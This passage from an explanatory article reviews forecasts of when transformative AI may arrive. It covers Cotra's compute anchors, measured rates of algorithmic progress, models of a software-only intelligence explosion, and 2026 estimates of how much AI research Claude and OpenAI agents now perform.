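By 2026, many forecasters thought Cotra's median of 2050 was much too late. Alexander mainly blamed the low rate of algorithmic progress she assumed. He concluded in Astral Codex Ten that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project", even when most of the rest is right. As of February 2026, he saw no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had predicted. Reasoning models had sped up progress from 2024, but Alexander did not think they broke the older trends. He gave Yudkowsky credit for the looser argument that AGI would probably come before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded sooner or because people found something better.

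Critics reply that estimating the compute required for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it wrong. Some also argue that her model could not include changes like reasoning models, which let developers improve results by using more compute on each answer.

Cotra did well on the easier part, expecting the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* contrasts this with a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records on general forecasting questions. In 2022, they predicted that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050. GPT-4.5 had already passed their 2050 figure in early 2025, costing about $390 million by the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. Cotra's forecast was well above that, but her error was much smaller than theirs.

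Cotra's compute requirement is harder to judge, because nobody had built transformative AI by early December 2026. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but that is only an impression. The stability of Cotra's median is not evidence that the requirement was right. When Alexander changed the weights and four other assumptions in her spreadsheet for his 2022 review, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of the changes offset each other.

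Some evidence does suggest that the anchors with long horizons may set the compute requirement too high. In Cotra's formula, raising the effective horizon from one second to four hours multiplies training compute by 14,400. Yet by February 2026, AI systems could do many tasks that take people hours, although their developers had done much of the training on next-word prediction, which has a horizon of about a second. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks also helped, so next-word prediction does not account for all of this ability. Alexander accepts that all the horizon lengths may have been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

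It is also too early to judge Yudkowsky's record. He says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a bad number, but commenters point out that he has implied dates himself. In 2017, he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. If AGI arrives in 2040, Cotra's original median and the date in that bet will each be off by about ten years.

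An arrival date would provide a rough test of Cotra's requirement. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If AGI arrives when effective compute first reaches the requirement, the date and the growth rate together imply what AGI would have taken with 2020 methods:

| Year AGI arrives | Implied requirement if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year | If it grows 36-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 3 × 10^35 FLOP |
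| 2030 | 2 × 10^33 FLOP | 4 × 10^38 FLOP |
| 2035 | 3 × 10^38 FLOP | 2 × 10^46 FLOP |

Both columns assume that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The first adds threefold annual algorithmic progress, and the second adds Anson Ho's guess of tenfold. If AGI arrived in 2030, the implied requirement would fit Cotra's genome anchor at the slower rate and slightly exceed her long-horizon anchor at the faster one, a difference of more than five orders of magnitude. Knowing the arrival date would therefore not be enough to tell whether she got the requirement wrong or only the rate of progress. Checking the requirement directly would mean training AGI using only the methods of 2020.

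## Whether requirements will keep falling

The compute needed for a given ability falls because researchers find better methods. To find them, people have to think of ideas and write code to test them, and the tests take compute. Larger training runs also contribute, because some methods, such as the Transformer, give their full benefit only at large scale. All of these inputs grew quickly while requirements fell. The fall could slow if these inputs stop growing, or speed up if AI systems take over the research.

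### What past improvements took to find

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

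Nine of the 36 took almost no operations to develop. Many of these were quicker ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors didn't need to train a model to check the result. Some still required a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, required hardware with about as much computing power as 50 H100s.

For the other improvements, the compute used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing power per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

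Barnett also considered legal limits on compute. About half of the 36 improvements would still have been possible if no project could have used more compute than GPT-2's training run, or more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although they could slow it more in the future. If the trends continue, a typical improvement in 2028 will require 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

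These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Barnett also did not measure how useful each improvement was, so half of the improvements may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but its estimated 352-fold gain over LSTMs applies only to training runs thousands of times larger than the original experiments.

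### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat compute for experiments as the main input to progress. They use a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the methods, measured as a compute-equivalent gain, and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve.

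The NanoGPT speedrun may be an example of ideas getting harder to find. The record time fell by about 14% a month on average up to March 2026, then by only about 5% in total over the next two months, which is a short period to judge from.

If E grows at a steady rate, the equation soon gives

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

with both rates in logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ / β at OpenAI. With that value, efficiency improves about 3.7-fold a year if experiment compute grows fourfold, but only 1.9-fold if it grows twofold. Progress slows even though researchers are running more experiments than ever.

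Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress in AI abilities both by limiting the size of training runs and by slowing improvement in methods. Whitfill and colleagues applied this reasoning to METR's time horizon, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

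Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date when AI can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moves from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow years.

The researchers checked their theory by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The theory predicts a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope in both families. One shared slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests. But the line flattened a little for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

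It is uncertain whether compute growth will slow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first obstacle. But the leading companies' compute has been growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more on how quickly the world makes chips.

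### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Other models allow for one, and whether it happens in them depends mainly on one number.

The returns to software research, r, measure how much efficiency improves with research effort. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

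Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Each improvement then helps produce the next, and progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Take an invented case in which the AI researchers, at their starting speed, would need one year to match all the research effort that came before them. If S is cumulative effort, with S = 1 at the start, then efficiency is S^r and S grows by S^r a year. Solving this gives the following gains in efficiency:

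| Years since automation | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 64 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 6.7 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 148 | – |

With r at 0.5, efficiency rises by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. Each doubling of effort takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes only 0.71 times as long, and the formula reaches infinity after exactly two years. That can't happen, so some limit the formula leaves out would have to apply first.

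Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency and research inputs grew in the past. If inputs grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, r would be ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.8. According to Epoch AI, some published estimates are above 1 and others below. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out two problems with these estimates.

Many estimates assume that efficiency improves about threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold, as Ho guesses, r in this example rises to about 1.7, and progress accelerates. But some of the measured improvement came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve r, back to about 0.8. Forethought's earlier comparison of growing and fixed-size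 runs points to a similar reduction.

A fixed supply of chips also limits experiments. Whitfill and colleagues give a version of their equation with two inputs, research labour with a weight of 0.67 and experiment compute with a weight of 0.33. If only labour can grow, the returns fall from 0.95 to about 0.64 (0.95 × 0.67). On those figures, automated research on a fixed stock of chips would not keep accelerating, although the result would change if past progress was much faster than estimated.

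Ho now thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before he looked into the evidence, but he still sees about a 15% chance that software efficiency will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. Automated researchers might find methods that work well without larger runs, or get large gains from better training data, which may depend less on scale. Ho is doubtful because human researchers would probably have found such methods already if they were easy to find.

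### Dividing the work among AI researchers

Automation could enormously increase the number of researchers, but a million researchers might not make progress a million times as fast as one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard models leave out this constraint. The models include diminishing returns but still allow any rate of progress given enough researchers.

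Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over.

AI research has the same problem because many experiments must happen in order. If a project needs ten week-long training runs, each designed using the result of the last, it takes ten weeks whether it has ten AI researchers or ten million. Faster chips would shorten the project, but more chips of the same speed would not. The researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell notes that copies of one model currently tend to share the same biases, so they explore fewer ideas than a human team of the same size.

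In Trammell's model, progress is limited by either research effort or the ability to divide and coordinate it, whichever is scarcer. If coordination improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ordinary condition on r still applies. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, though it takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r below 1 rules out an explosion in this model as well, so coordination matters only when r is high enough.

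AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers. New copies start with everything the model already knows, and they can share code and records of experiments immediately. They can also become more intelligent over time, and they won't leave to start a rival company. Trammell therefore expects automation to speed up research greatly, and possibly to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

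Nobody has measured how quickly coordination improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and the same amount of time, then recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

### Whether data would hold automated research back

Forethought found no shortage of data that would stop an intelligence explosion. Better software, by definition, reaches the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment, so the quantity of data need not grow. However, Forethought identifies two other data problems that would slow the explosion.

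Developers have improved the quality of their data by filtering it and by paying experts to write demonstrations, but both methods draw on what people already know. Once AI systems are better than the best people, they will have to create better examples themselves, which will take compute. They can do this by thinking for longer, or by building difficult problems with answers that a computer can check.

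The other problem is that an AI system could be worse at using a new method it invents than at using the old one, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the Transformer partly because people have written a vast number of explanations of it and programs that use it. A system that invents a replacement will have no such material to learn from, and models still need many examples to learn something new.

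Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each would slow every step by about the same proportion. If successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% delay makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the total time.

The conclusion depends on the delay staying about the same length. When r is 1.5, each doubling of effort takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the difficulty of making good data grew more than 1.41-fold with each doubling, that growth would cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant delay, but no measurements above human level, because none are possible yet.

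Data could matter more before AI research is fully automated. Developers have plenty of code to train on, but much less material showing how a good researcher chooses what to work on. Forethought thinks this shortage could significantly delay the automation.

### How much research AI does now

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that this estimate is for August and that the share in February was under 1%.

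On the scale Anthropic used, AI leads a task when it does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the measured work, but it did none of that work entirely on its own.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so errors the two models share could affect the result.

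The 26% is a share of work and doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If tasks that take 26% of researchers' time took no time, and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other tasks. It could be smaller if the automated tasks weren't bottlenecks. The rise from under 1% may also exaggerate the change, since a modest improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once.

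OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Agents still did very little high-level planning. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI's compute had also grown.

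OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures might suggest. As AI takes over some tasks, those hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. Compute may also become a tighter limit.

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and dropped to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence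 METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The 80% is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute for their experiments, and that this compute deserves part of the credit. One of the models Tadepalli uses is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

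If labour and compute both double, software progress doubles, and compute contributes 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After accounting for the added compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI contributed less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration.

By the same formula, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double software progress with no extra compute. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that doubling overall AI progress would take about a fivefold speedup of labour. Anthropic's statement implied that it would take a roughly 40-fold speedup, which Redwood Research thinks is far too high. Surveys of how much time AI saves researchers are therefore hard to convert into a rate of progress.

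Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably passed the level its safety policy describes as dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the coming year. But a single doubling could come from an r above or below 1, as the first rows of the table show, and it takes several more doublings to tell which.

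### How low a requirement could go

Even if research keeps getting faster, reaching a given ability may require some minimum amount of compute. The best known method gives only an upper limit on that minimum, because someone may find a better one. Establishing a lower bound requires a proof that no method, including those nobody has invented, can use less compute than that bound.

Matrix multiplication is the main calculation in training a neural network. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 operations. Over several decades, researchers found methods that lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Each method lowered the upper limit on the number of operations needed, but did not rule out a better method.

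Any method has to calculate all n^2 entries of the answer, so 2 is a lower bound on the exponent. That alone doesn't show that a method with an exponent of 2 exists.

Both limits are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the number of operations grows as matrices become extremely large and leave out constant factors. They therefore don't determine how much computation it takes to train an AI system. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n^3 is 10^12 and n^2.37 is about 3 × 10^9. But if the faster method's constant factor were more than about 330 times larger, it would take more operations than the ordinary method at that size.

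Developers can also avoid much of the multiplication. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and a better training method might need fewer tokens or a smaller model. A lower bound on matrix multiplication sets a minimum on the computation needed to multiply two large matrices in general, but not on how many matrix multiplications a system needs in order to learn.

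No comparable minimum is known for general ability. A model that can recall a billion independent bits must have at least that much storage, but nobody has a similar argument for the compute needed to learn to reason or do research. The human brain doesn't set a minimum either. If a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by age 32, that is enough for at least one kind of learner, with the help of whatever evolution supplied, but another kind might need less.

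Requirements can't fall at a constant rate forever. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take no more than one operation after 26 years if requirements fell tenfold each year, or after about 55 years if they fell threefold. The rate must drop well before then, but nobody has shown whether it will drop after requirements fall by another factor of ten or by a factor of a billion.
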